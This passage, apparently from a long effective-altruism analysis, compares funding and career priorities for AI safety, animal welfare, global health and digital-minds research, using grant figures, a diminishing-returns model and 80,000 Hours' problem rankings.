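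Some funders choose their causes in advance and so never make most of this comparison. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which aims mainly to reduce catastrophic risks, allocated about $34 million among 89 organisations in 2025. About $29.4 million, or 86%, went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity, according to an estimate based on the descriptions on the organisations' websites. Because some organisations work on more than one cause, the AI figure could be anywhere from $28.2 million to $30.6 million. The remaining $2.3 million or so went to other subjects, including forecasting, fertility and longevity. The fund used to give more to work on other dangers, such as nuclear war, but several of its past grantees have since moved into AI.

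### Who replaced Good Ventures

The Navigation Fund, a foundation then in its first year of making grants, covered much of the gap for animals. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, it made a non-binding commitment to support, until the end of 2026, all the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer fund.

This meant about $1 million for the Wild Animal Initiative, which promotes scientific research on wild animal welfare. Open Philanthropy had been giving it $2 million a year, about half its budget, through a grant due to end in June 2026. New York University's wild animal welfare programme was to get about $200,000 a year for a year and a half.

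This gave the two groups time but didn't replace the growth they had expected. The Wild Animal Initiative had hoped for larger grants and for Open Philanthropy to support new projects, such as a field trial of wildlife contraception. Instead, it expected to cut its spending by perhaps 40%, mostly by giving less to academic researchers. It thought The Navigation Fund would probably renew its support for 2027 but probably not for 2028.

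Rethink Priorities was also affected, since Good Ventures had paid for much of its recent work on invertebrates. In a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, it reported that The Navigation Fund would sustain its insect work through 2026, but that other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It also believed, more speculatively, that it had lost significant money for research on digital sentience. The EA Animal Welfare Fund later granted $214,678 for a leader and a flexible budget for Rethink Priorities' work on neglected animals, according to the fund's report on its late 2025 grants. The fund recommended only $5.39 million in grants over about a year, so it couldn't have replaced Good Ventures on its own.

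Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures set up the Digital Sentience Consortium in 2025 to fund work on digital minds. Its announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, offered research fellowships, money for people changing careers, and grants for practical projects. The Navigation Fund has since handed its part of this work to the Astera Institute, a science foundation, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

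In a second round in 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million, plus research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year. Longview thought that the main obstacle was how few people worked in the field, and that research on which features go with sentience needed to grow at least tenfold. Because so much is uncertain, it preferred rigorous, open-minded work to advocacy for a particular view. It also warned that excessive sympathy for AI systems could block measures needed for safety. A campaigner already convinced that AI systems deserve rights would therefore have had a harder time getting this money than a researcher investigating whether they do.

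### How much goes to longtermist moral circle work

Most of the roughly $149 million for animals paid for cage-free campaigns and other work meant to help animals soon. Nobody publishes a total for moral circle work aimed mainly at the far future, but the accounts of a few organisations give a rough idea of its size.

| Work | Approximate money | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute | $0.26 million a year | Spending in 2023 |
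| Eleos AI | $0.76 million a year | Revenue in 2024 |
| All work on digital minds, including both groups | $2–5 million a year | Birnbaum's "low millions" |
| Wild Animal Initiative and New York University | $4.2 million a year | Spending before the expected cuts, plus The Navigation Fund's grant |
| Rethink Priorities' invertebrate projects | $0.9 million in total | Budget to the end of 2026 |

The Sentience Institute figures come from Cause IQ's *Sentience Institute*, which summarizes the institute's tax filings. The Eleos figures come from Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc*, which puts Eleos's annual budget at $300,000. Rethink Priorities supplied its own estimate. The $2–5 million range is one interpretation of Birnbaum's phrase, which was a guess.

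If only work on digital minds counts as longtermist moral circle work, the category received about 0.1–0.25% of the movement's money. Adding work on wild animals and invertebrates brings the total to about $7–10 million, or at most 0.5%. That total is probably too high, because much research on shrimp or wild birds is meant to help those animals within a few years. Either way, the sum is a small fraction of ordinary animal welfare spending.

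Even the digital minds money may not all be longtermist. A commenter on Longview's plans was only weakly enthusiastic about its private Digital Sentience Fund, because they expected it to attract people who study whether today's AI systems are conscious rather than what kinds of minds will eventually spread through space. The fund's manager replied that the goal was to make the long-term future go well, but that broad research and building the field were among the best ways to do that. Another commenter agreed, arguing that society will settle the treatment of digital minds politically, so the best preparation is a community with a good reputation and useful contacts. If the first commenter is right, the longtermist total is lower than $2 million.

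A looser definition could also make the total far higher. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years studying how the brain produces conscious experience, thinking and intelligent behaviour. This is neuroscience, though the results might help researchers judge whether a machine is conscious. Counting it would multiply the estimate by more than ten.

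On the narrow estimate, catastrophic risk work gets 120 to 300 times as much money as longtermist moral circle work. An extra $1 million would enlarge the digital minds field by 20–50% and catastrophic risk work by less than 0.2%. Moral circle work is therefore far more neglected, which is the advantage Anthis's 2018 argument relied on. To cancel that advantage, a given percentage increase in funding would have to do at least 120 times as much good in catastrophic risk work as in moral circle work. That is possible if, as Birnbaum suspects, nobody yet has effective ways to influence how digital minds fare.

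Some projects do seem ready for more money. A notice from Longview, reproduced by Granted AI, listed about $2.5 million in projects it had vetted after the consortium's first round but couldn't fund. Funding them all would have increased the field's budget by at least half. But the backlog was small by the standards of AI safety, since a single grant at the top of Longview's 2026 range would have used up most of that sum.

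### $4.5 billion for global health

The largest recent funding decision favoured GiveWell's recommendations, rather than moral circle advocacy or extinction risk work. On 30 November 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would put $4.5 billion into these recommendations over three years: $1 billion for 2026, $1.5 billion for GiveWell's usual range of programmes in 2027, and $2 billion for malaria in 2027 and 2028. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving had planned to give only $175 million in 2026.

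The main reason for the increase is that Tuna and Moskovitz want to spend faster. Reid expects much more money for global health from Good Ventures and other donors in the coming years. As donors fund the best programmes, the next life becomes more expensive to save, so it makes sense to spend some of the money earlier, while saving lives is cheaper. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use larger sums. By late November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, for about $373 million.

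These are reasons for spending on global health now rather than later. Reid's announcement doesn't compare malaria nets with cage-free campaigns or AI safety, and worldview diversification doesn't require that comparison. Someone who thinks cage-free campaigns or AI safety work does far more good per dollar could accept everything in the announcement and still prefer to spend the money differently.

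The commitment averages $1.5 billion a year, about ten times what the whole movement gave to animals in 2025. If all other giving stayed at its 2025 level, the share for animals would fall from 7.5% to less than 5%, and the share for catastrophic risks from 30% to less than 20%, even though neither cause would have lost any money. Other giving won't stay the same, especially with AI safety grants growing quickly, but the example shows why a falling share is a poor measure of neglect. How much a further donation can achieve for hens or digital minds depends on the money already going to them, which a larger budget for malaria nets doesn't change.

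## Whether growing AI safety funding changes the answer

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. A single funder plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. If each further dollar achieves less than the one before, a donation to AI safety now does less good than one did in 2018, when Anthis argued for moral circle work.

### Pledged, granted and spent

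Most of the growth in AI safety funding comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million by September 2026.

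*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the EA Forum, estimates what other funders give as well:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Everyone else | about $60 million | about $90 million |
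| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

Many of these figures are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through one another.

Organisations can take years to spend what a funder commits. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that does mathematically rigorous alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Kairos, which trains people for careers in AI safety, has $50 million for two years. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. The Kairos, Redwood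 and Epoch grants total $188 million but pay for about $83 million of work a year. If the whole $1 billion followed the same schedule, it would pay for about $440 million a year.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is further from spending, since it invites people to found AI safety organisations that don't exist yet.

The wealth from Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is even further off. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify when the founders will give or to whom (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until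 spring 2027. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which might give money directly to particular groups or help workers affected by AI.

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), a widely read essay, argues that AI wealth will transform charity. Pollard reports its estimate as at least $37 billion a year for all causes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects about $40 billion, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warned that wealthy people have historically given away about 1–1.5% of their wealth a year, while Ransohoff assumed around 10%. At the historical rate, the $37 billion would fall to $3.7–5.6 billion.

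Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) breaks this kind of forecast into three uncertain factors:

future money for a cause = value of the assets × share given away soon × share of that for the cause

If each factor could be half or double the best guess, the result could be anywhere from an eighth of the forecast to eight times as much.

### The mathematics of diminishing returns

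A simple formula covers most of the usual assumptions:

value of the next dollar = a / S^k

S is a field's annual budget, a reflects the scale and tractability of its problem, and k measures how quickly returns diminish, with 0 meaning they don't. If k is 1, the total benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, so tripling a $5 million budget adds as much benefit as tripling a $500 million one. 80,000 Hours favours this curve, and Dickens's 2026 model uses a related inverse rule. Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does about twice as much good implies a k of about 0.7.

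Suppose work on digital minds gets $5 million a year and AI safety gets $500 million, roughly the 2025 figures. The table shows how many times as much good the next dollar does in digital minds work as in AI safety, assuming equal scale and tractability.

| k | Smaller field's advantage | If AI safety's budget triples | If the smaller budget triples instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 17 | 5.8 |
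| 0.7 | 25 | 54 | 12 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 33 |

Tripling AI safety's budget cuts the value of its next dollar to 33% of what it was if k is 1, 46% if k is 0.7, and 58% if k is 0.5. If AI safety is 50 times as good as digital minds work on scale and tractability combined, the increase changes which is the better use of a dollar only when k is near 0.7. Digital minds work is better both before and after the increase if k is 1, and AI safety is better both times if k is 0.5.

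One year's growth therefore matters mainly to people who were already close to undecided. The growth since 2017 matters to more people, because a 200-fold increase divides the value of a dollar by 200 if k is 1 and by 14 if k is 0.5. Older estimates need a similar correction. When Greaves and MacAskill estimated what $1 billion could do about AI risk, the only major foundation in the field gave less than $30 million a year. If nothing else had changed, Coefficient Giving's rise to $1 billion would divide their figure by at least 33 if k is 1, or by about 6 if k is 0.5.

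Annual budgets may be the wrong thing to compare. Research findings last, so returns may depend on a field's total spending to date. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. Adding $1.8 billion to $5 billion lowers the value of the next dollar by only about a quarter, even if k is 1.

### Where the curve could be wrong

The formula is least reliable for tiny fields. As S approaches zero, the formula's value for the next dollar approaches infinity, but the first $10,000 in a new field may achieve nothing, because somebody has to find a founder, register an organisation and hire enough people to do useful work. Resolution aims for a "critical mass" of researchers working closely together, and half that number may produce much less than half the results. Fixed costs like these weaken the case for digital minds work more than the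 case for AI safety, which has already paid many of them.

But returns can rise while a field is young. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme. MATS began with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 in 2023 and later merged with Resolution.

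Funders picked these examples because they succeeded, so the average early grant did worse. A later $160 million grant is evidence of another funder's confidence, but not of a fall in risk. Still, if early grants have unusually high returns, that now favours work on digital minds, which has a budget of $2–5 million a year, smaller than AI safety's was in 2017.

A shortage of people can make the value of extra money fall faster than the formula predicts. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. While this shortage lasts, another dollar given to Coefficient Giving may only add to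 the money waiting to be granted. The shortage also makes a skilled worker more valuable, so the best area to donate to may differ from the best area to work in.

The supply of workers responds to money and interest. Kairos's research training programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, although the number of strong applications rose more slowly. Kairos grew from three employees in January 2026 to 12 and aims to have 18 by the end of the year. In the comments on its announcement, one reader warned that it might be expanding in too many directions, and another worried that its trainees would help AI companies move faster.

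Kairos has traced about 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after its programmes, a count it considers conservative. The highest cost per recruit in the earlier field-building estimates was $40,000. To match even that, the $50 million would have to bring in 1,250 people. Recruits alone aren't a fair test, because Kairos will also spend some of the money on starting new organisations, but the figure shows how much a programme has to grow to keep its returns steady.

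Funders may soon be able to buy research without as much hiring. Resolution plans to spend heavily on computing so that AI models can do part of the theoretical work. If a model's work is good enough, $10 million can buy more of it immediately, so returns to funding diminish more slowly. Researchers studying digital minds can use the same models, but the approach suits alignment theory better because an AI's proof of a theorem is much easier to check than its argument about consciousness.

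The AI safety problem may also be growing. In 2017 there were no capable AI agents to test or contain. Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly because its staff now think AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years. If the amount of useful safety work to do triples along with the budget, the next dollar does as much good as before. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a 200-fold increase in money has made donations 200 times less valuable. But progress in AI also creates more systems that might have welfare and leaves less time to decide how to treat them. Both fields have more to do, and it isn't clear which problem is growing faster.

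### What grantmakers report about the next grant

Grantmakers see the projects that more money would fund, so their reports are the most direct evidence about diminishing returns, but this evidence is mixed.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The commenter asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to find good uses for money if they were so easy to find. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other funders to stay independent, and some are waiting for staff to review them. Others could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard "on the current margin", as we would expect if extra funding has diminishing returns.

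Hazell, who used to work there, saw proposals that plausibly met the standard rejected or left waiting because staff lacked time. He adds that some parts of the field don't yet show strong diminishing returns. But Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants for the same funder, had earlier commented that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, told donors that more money would pay for projects about as good as, or slightly worse than, the ones it had barely accepted.

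Most of these people were recruiting grantmakers or raising money, which gave them a reason to emphasise that good projects were going unfunded. 80,000 Hours, which also recommends grantmaking as a career, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. It does warn new grantmakers that a project may still need money because other funders had good reasons to reject it (adverse selection).

None of the reports gives a value for k. To estimate it, a funder would have to compare the weakest grants it made at two different budgets:

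k = ln(value per dollar of the weakest grant before / value after) / ln(budget after / budget before)

If Coefficient Giving's budget rose 2.5-fold and its weakest grant then did half as much good per dollar, k would be ln 2 / ln 2.5, or about 0.76. In global health, Coefficient Giving aims for each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It doesn't use that measure for AI safety, where its grantmakers rely more on judgement, so its staff might struggle to calculate k for that field.

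### How much moral circle work could use

Suppose a funder has $1.5 billion for AI safety and moral circle work, and thinks AI safety would do ten times as much good per dollar if the two had equal budgets. The funder should divide the money so that the next dollar does equal good in both. If k, which measures how quickly returns diminish, is 1, AI safety should get 10 times as much as moral circle work, which would get about $136 million. If k is 0.5, AI safety should get 100 times as much, and moral circle work about $15 million. The more slowly returns diminish, the larger the share that should go to the better field.

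At an assumed $200,000 per worker, $15 million would pay for 75 people to work on digital minds and $136 million would pay for 680, in a field that probably has fewer than 50. The field could use a few million dollars fairly quickly because Longview has a backlog of vetted projects, but it would need time to train researchers and find leaders before it could use much more. A donor with $100 million therefore can't take full advantage of the field's neglect the way a donor with $100,000 can.

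Work on AI and animals is in a similar position. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* describes very little funding, only one small organisation doing direct work, and almost no technical talent in the animal movement. It includes a request for donations to a new Falcon Fund that would get basic projects started. The lack of organisations makes the field neglected, but also limits how quickly it can use money.

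Farm-animal groups could use far more money. In *The $120 million question*, Senterra Funders, a network of donors, asked four large animal funds how much they could spend in 2026 beyond the roughly $300 million a year the movement already gets. The funds proposed $185.4 million. After removing overlaps, weaker projects and projects unlikely to interest the expected donors, Senterra arrived at $126.2 million if the funds could find enough grantmakers and $96.2 million if they couldn't. It put the chance of finding enough grantmakers at 80%, which gives an expected total of about $120 million. It expected that the groups could use at least double that in 2027.

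Senterra wanted projects roughly as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns, "within roughly an order of magnitude, or better", so some could be only a tenth as cost-effective. If k is 1, raising the movement's budget from $300 million to $420 million would reduce the value of the next dollar by only 29%, a much smaller drop than Senterra's standard allows. Although Senterra was encouraging people to give, the funds' lists of specific plans are better evidence of room for more money than the assumption that any small field can grow.

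Most of the plans would help farmed animals soon, with 50–60% of the money going to methods that already work, such as cage-free campaigns. Senterra would spend some of the money on movement-building and cultural change, which might also influence the far future. The $120 million therefore shows that animal advocacy has room to grow, but it is weak evidence about moral circle work aimed at AI.

### Whether the new donors are likely to fund it

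Lewis Bollard (2026) writes in *The AI Windfall* that people who recently became rich from AI gave tens of millions of dollars to help factory-farmed animals in 2026, and that many plan to give much more. Bollard expects talent, strategy and discipline to replace money as the animal movement's main limits. Kankyoku (2026) suggested in January, in *Input needed AI animal advocacy*, that money might no longer be what holds the movement back.

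Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, much of it from mid-sized donors. This would help his group, which was preparing to cut its spending after losing Good Ventures' support. But Shorb had been in touch with only a couple of Anthropic employees, and his forecast reflects hope, not committed funding.

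New donors are likely to favour AI safety over digital minds. 80,000 Hours says that hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned about AI safety, which is closely related to their work. Senterra concentrated on animal projects with fairly quick results because it thought many of the new donors would prefer them. If it was right, much of what they give to animal causes will go to helping hens and fish rather than to work on values in the far future. The best prospects for funding work on digital minds are funders that already support it, such as Longview and Macroscopic Ventures, whose giving is growing quickly.

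These patterns affect when to give as well as where. *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA* (Anschell 2026) considers what would happen if effective-altruist giving doubled in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028, an eightfold increase. If k is 1 and AI safety's budget grew eightfold while the budget for digital minds stayed the same, a dollar for AI safety would do an eighth as much good as before, while the value of a dollar for digital minds would not change. If both budgets grew eightfold, neither field would gain an advantage over the other, but giving early would be better in both.

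That growth may not happen, since much of the expected money depends on AI companies' share prices. Bollard suggests that donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI make longer commitments, to help charities survive a fall in those prices. This would be especially useful for digital minds groups, because a few gifts of shares could double the field, and a crash could then leave half of its workers without pay.

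## How career advisers rank the two

Someone choosing a job usually has to pick one cause, while a donor can split money between hen welfare and AI safety. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good it thinks an additional worker could do on them, and has put AI and catastrophic pandemics at the top since 2016.

80,000 Hours added factory farming to its list of top problems in 2024. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* cites the enormous number of animals and spending of only about $410 million a year on the problem. 80,000 Hours judged factory farming roughly as pressing as smaller existential risks, such as nuclear weapons. It still ranked AI higher, because it thought the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century could plausibly reach single-digit or even double-digit percentages.

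It mentioned that there may be few ways to affect the far future predictably, and that the future may not be good on balance. Both doubts favour work on factory farming, but neither implies that campaigns for hens will improve the values of later generations, so the promotion wasn't an endorsement of Anthis's case for moral circle work.

80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AGI, which it thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* describes how it rebuilt the list in June to reflect this focus. It added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and made nuclear weapons part of a broader entry on great power conflict.

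As of August 2026, the 80,000 Hours career guide ranked three problems nearly equal at the top: losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Great power conflict came next, followed by factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change. The guide added that the right person might do even more good by pioneering work on an emerging issue such as the moral status of digital minds.

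The list has no entry for widening the moral circle as such. The closest entries are factory farming, wild animal suffering, digital minds and "s-risks" (risks of suffering on a vast scale), which 80,000 Hours counts among its emerging priorities. The top three are not all extinction risks either, since a dictator with an army of obedient AI systems could leave humanity alive in a permanently bad future. The ranking therefore shows a clearer preference for work on AI than for ensuring survival over improving the quality of the future.

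### The premises behind the order

80,000 Hours names four views behind the ranking: that AGI could soon transform the world, that existential risks deserve special attention because of their scale, that future generations matter, and that it is worth working on problems where success is very uncertain. Someone who rejects all four should give factory farming and global health a higher priority. If they also think nonhumans don't matter, global health might come first. But someone who cares only about people alive today and expects AGI by 2030 would plausibly still put AI and pandemics at the top.

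These examples leave out pessimists, who might accept all four views and still expect the future to be bad. A pessimist could agree that AI is the most important subject but would rather work on how AI systems treat other minds than on whether humanity survives.

80,000 Hours (2026) largely agrees with moral circle advocates about who counts. It wants to improve the welfare of all beings "regardless of location or substrate", which includes animals and any digital minds that have interests. But it focuses on AI risks because it thinks they are urgent, neglected and possible to reduce while people are still writing the relevant laws.

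### How digital minds score

80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* rates the problem as extremely large and neglected. In mid-2024, perhaps a few dozen people worked on its most important questions. Building a research field looked feasible, but progress may depend on settling some questions about consciousness that philosophers have argued over for centuries.

The guide cites an estimate that the future could hold up to 10^43 human lives or 10^58 human-like digital minds, and warns against putting much weight on either figure. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would also prevent digital minds from existing, so the larger number isn't a reason to put them ahead of survival. The case for prioritising them depends on whether work done now will change how people treat them. The guide puts the chance that the benefits of this work will last thousands or millions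 of years at no more than 1 in 1,000.

A rough calculation shows how work on digital minds could still compete with AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that doubling the resources devoted to a problem might solve 1% of it if it is hard, and 10% or more if it is easier. If 50 people work on digital minds and doubling that number would solve 1% of the problem, one more person would solve about 0.02%. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that the benefit lasts, the expected lasting gain from that person is one five-millionth of the problem.

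Now suppose that 10,000 people work on AI risk, the risk is 10%, and doubling the workforce would cut that risk by a tenth. Each additional person then lowers the risk by about one in a million. If permanently solving the digital minds problem is worth as much as averting an AI catastrophe, the average worker does five times as much good in AI safety. But someone who would be ten times as productive in digital minds research should choose that field instead. And if doubling the digital minds field would solve 10% of the problem, even the average worker would do twice as much good there as in AI safety.

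This average includes a high chance of failure. 80,000 Hours warns that people who enter an emerging field will find few employers or collaborators, may discover that the problem matters less than they thought, and could harm the field by shaping it badly. It offers AI safety as a hopeful precedent, since early entrants to that field had unusually large effects.

80,000 Hours recommends research over campaigning because people could care too much about AI systems as well as too little. It supports widening the moral circle in general but is wary of people becoming advocates for AI at this stage. Because there are few jobs working on digital minds, it suggests that some people start in AI safety or governance and switch later. A career devoted to digital minds might therefore start out much like one devoted to preventing extinction.

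The guide also suggests advanced degrees, advice that partly conflicts with the organisation's newer forecasts. If transformative AI arrives within five years, a student who starts a doctorate now may finish after AI companies and governments have made the important choices. An experienced machine learning researcher or lawyer could contribute much sooner.

### Advisers with other premises

Animal Advocacy Careers helps people who want to work for animals, so its advice begins after they have chosen a cause. It set out to fill gaps in the movement's workforce, but found this much harder than expected because charities advertised few jobs and struggled to fill them. *Charity evaluation*, an outside review, found that animal groups highly value access to qualified candidates.

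Mee, who heads Animal Advocacy Careers, increasingly thinks that some of the best jobs for helping animals are outside charities, in government, industry, retail and the media. A supermarket's egg buyer might move more hens out of cages than one more campaigner could. But that job may do little to widen anyone's moral circle, for the same reason that cage-free pledges may not.

Probably Good, another careers charity, advises on a wider set of issues than 80,000 Hours now does. It suits someone who isn't convinced that AI matters most, or who wants to compare several causes before choosing.

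The advisers' different recommendations are weak evidence of which cause is better. An organisation founded to help animal advocates would recommend animal advocacy, as its clients would expect, even if AI safety work did ten times as much good.

### Where people work

In the movement's 2024 survey, about 630 people who do effective-altruist work chose an average of 1.6 causes each.

| Cause | People | Share |
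|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 266 | 42% |
| Building the effective altruism movement | 198 | 31% |
| Global health | 119 | 19% |
| Animal welfare | 115 | 18% |
| Biosecurity | 87 | 14% |
| Other existential risks | 72 | 11% |
| Comparing causes | 49 | 8% |
| Other | 74 | 12% |

AI risks had 2.3 times as many workers as animal welfare. Adding the answers for biosecurity and other existential risks raises the ratio to 3.7, but that counts twice anyone who works on both AI and biosecurity, so the true ratio for existential risk as a whole is between the two. The movement's money was split about four to one in favour of catastrophic risks in 2025, so its workers appear to be somewhat less concentrated on those risks than its money is.

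The survey probably misses many animal advocates, since people can campaign for animals without feeling any connection to effective altruism. It also has no category for digital minds, so it can't show how many people do longtermist moral circle work.

The gap between the causes was smaller in people's opinions than in their jobs. In *EA Survey 2024*, respondents gave AI risks and global health the highest priority, followed by biosecurity and, unlike in previous years, animal welfare.

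### Why advice to workers and donors can differ

The value of a person's work depends heavily on the job they do, whereas a dollar is equally useful whoever gives it. 80,000 Hours says that a person might have 100 times as much impact in a role that suits them better. That could easily outweigh the difference between AI safety and factory farming, so the organisation accepts that some people should work on lower-ranked problems.

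80,000 Hours now gives less weight to a person's fit with a cause when choosing which jobs to advertise. In July 2026, its *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in animal welfare, global health and climate change. The board's manager argued that fit usually depends on the type of role, since every cause needs people in operations, strategy and communications. This argument is convincing for an accountant but less convincing for someone who has spent ten years negotiating with egg producers, because that person's contacts and knowledge would be of little use at an AI safety institute.

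The manager conceded that work unrelated to AI "remains much more tractable", but thought the urgency and importance of AI outweighed this. The board still lists jobs that connect AI with animals, though there can't be many because so few organisations do that work. It also keeps junior animal welfare jobs, mainly because they teach skills that people could later use in AI work.

That policy could hurt animal charities if *AI, Talent, and the Future of Animal Advocacy* (Balderson, 2026) is right that AI will reduce the number of junior jobs and make charities rely more on experienced people from fields such as technology and consulting. 80,000 Hours would then have stopped advertising the jobs that matter most to animal charities, while hoping that the junior staff they train will eventually leave to work on AI. It has tried to limit the damage by linking to other job boards, including the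 one run by Animal Advocacy Careers.

Whether a person should work or donate also depends on what a field lacks. Animal Advocacy Careers has encouraged people to donate to animal groups from well-paid jobs elsewhere, because many groups can't afford the staff they want. If Kankyoku is right that money may no longer limit the movement, that advice is out of date, and a skilled manager would do more good by joining a charity than by donating to one.

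Neglect also affects workers and donors differently. A donor with $200,000 can fund a new job in digital minds research, but a graduate with no savings can't take a job that nobody has funded, however valuable it would be.

### Whether the rankings follow the evidence

80,000 Hours moved climate change down its ranking in 2024, partly because annual climate finance had nearly doubled to $1.265 trillion and extreme warming looked less likely. AI safety funding has since grown much faster in percentage terms, yet AI has stayed at the top. The two decisions are consistent if the AI problem has grown enough to offset the extra funding, but nobody has measured whether it has.

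New evidence is also more likely to change 80,000 Hours' views on AI than on animals. The job board's manager attributed the July decision to a series of unexpectedly capable AI models. But 80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI, and it warns that its views on them probably won't stay current. Widespread failure to keep egg pledges, or a breakthrough in Asia, would therefore be unlikely to change factory farming's ranking.

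The ranking isn't independent of the funders' choices. A policy quoted in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* describes regular surveys of experts and of general advisers "who share our values". 80,000 Hours also draws on research and advice from its main funder, Coefficient Giving. When the two agree that AI matters most, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent organizations would be.

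The advice also changes how neglected the fields are. Neel Nanda was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers, and he now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally. Many others 80,000 Hours advised before 2020 also lead AI safety teams. Each of them made the field a little less neglected, which slightly reduced the value of the next recruit.

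Causes that an adviser drops, by contrast, become more neglected, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged when it shifted to AGI in 2025. One commenter feared that smaller organisations couldn't soon replace an adviser with 13 years of experience and a trusted name. The reply was that work on present suffering remained extremely valuable, but that the organisation's own next efforts would do most good on AI. By 80,000 Hours' own framework, though, its departure makes the next person to enter animal advocacy more valuable.

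In the year or so after that shift, 88% of its job board users clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs, and 8% only or mostly on others. These figures don't show how much influence it has, because users may have come to the board already caring about AI, or they may have clicked on AI jobs because the board had started to favour those jobs.

Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that AI risks and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them. Animal welfare's ratings began rising years before 80,000 Hours moved factory farming up its ranking, so members weren't simply copying that ranking. For a decade, both the ranking and progress in AI have pushed members to rate AI risks higher, and the survey can't separate their effects.
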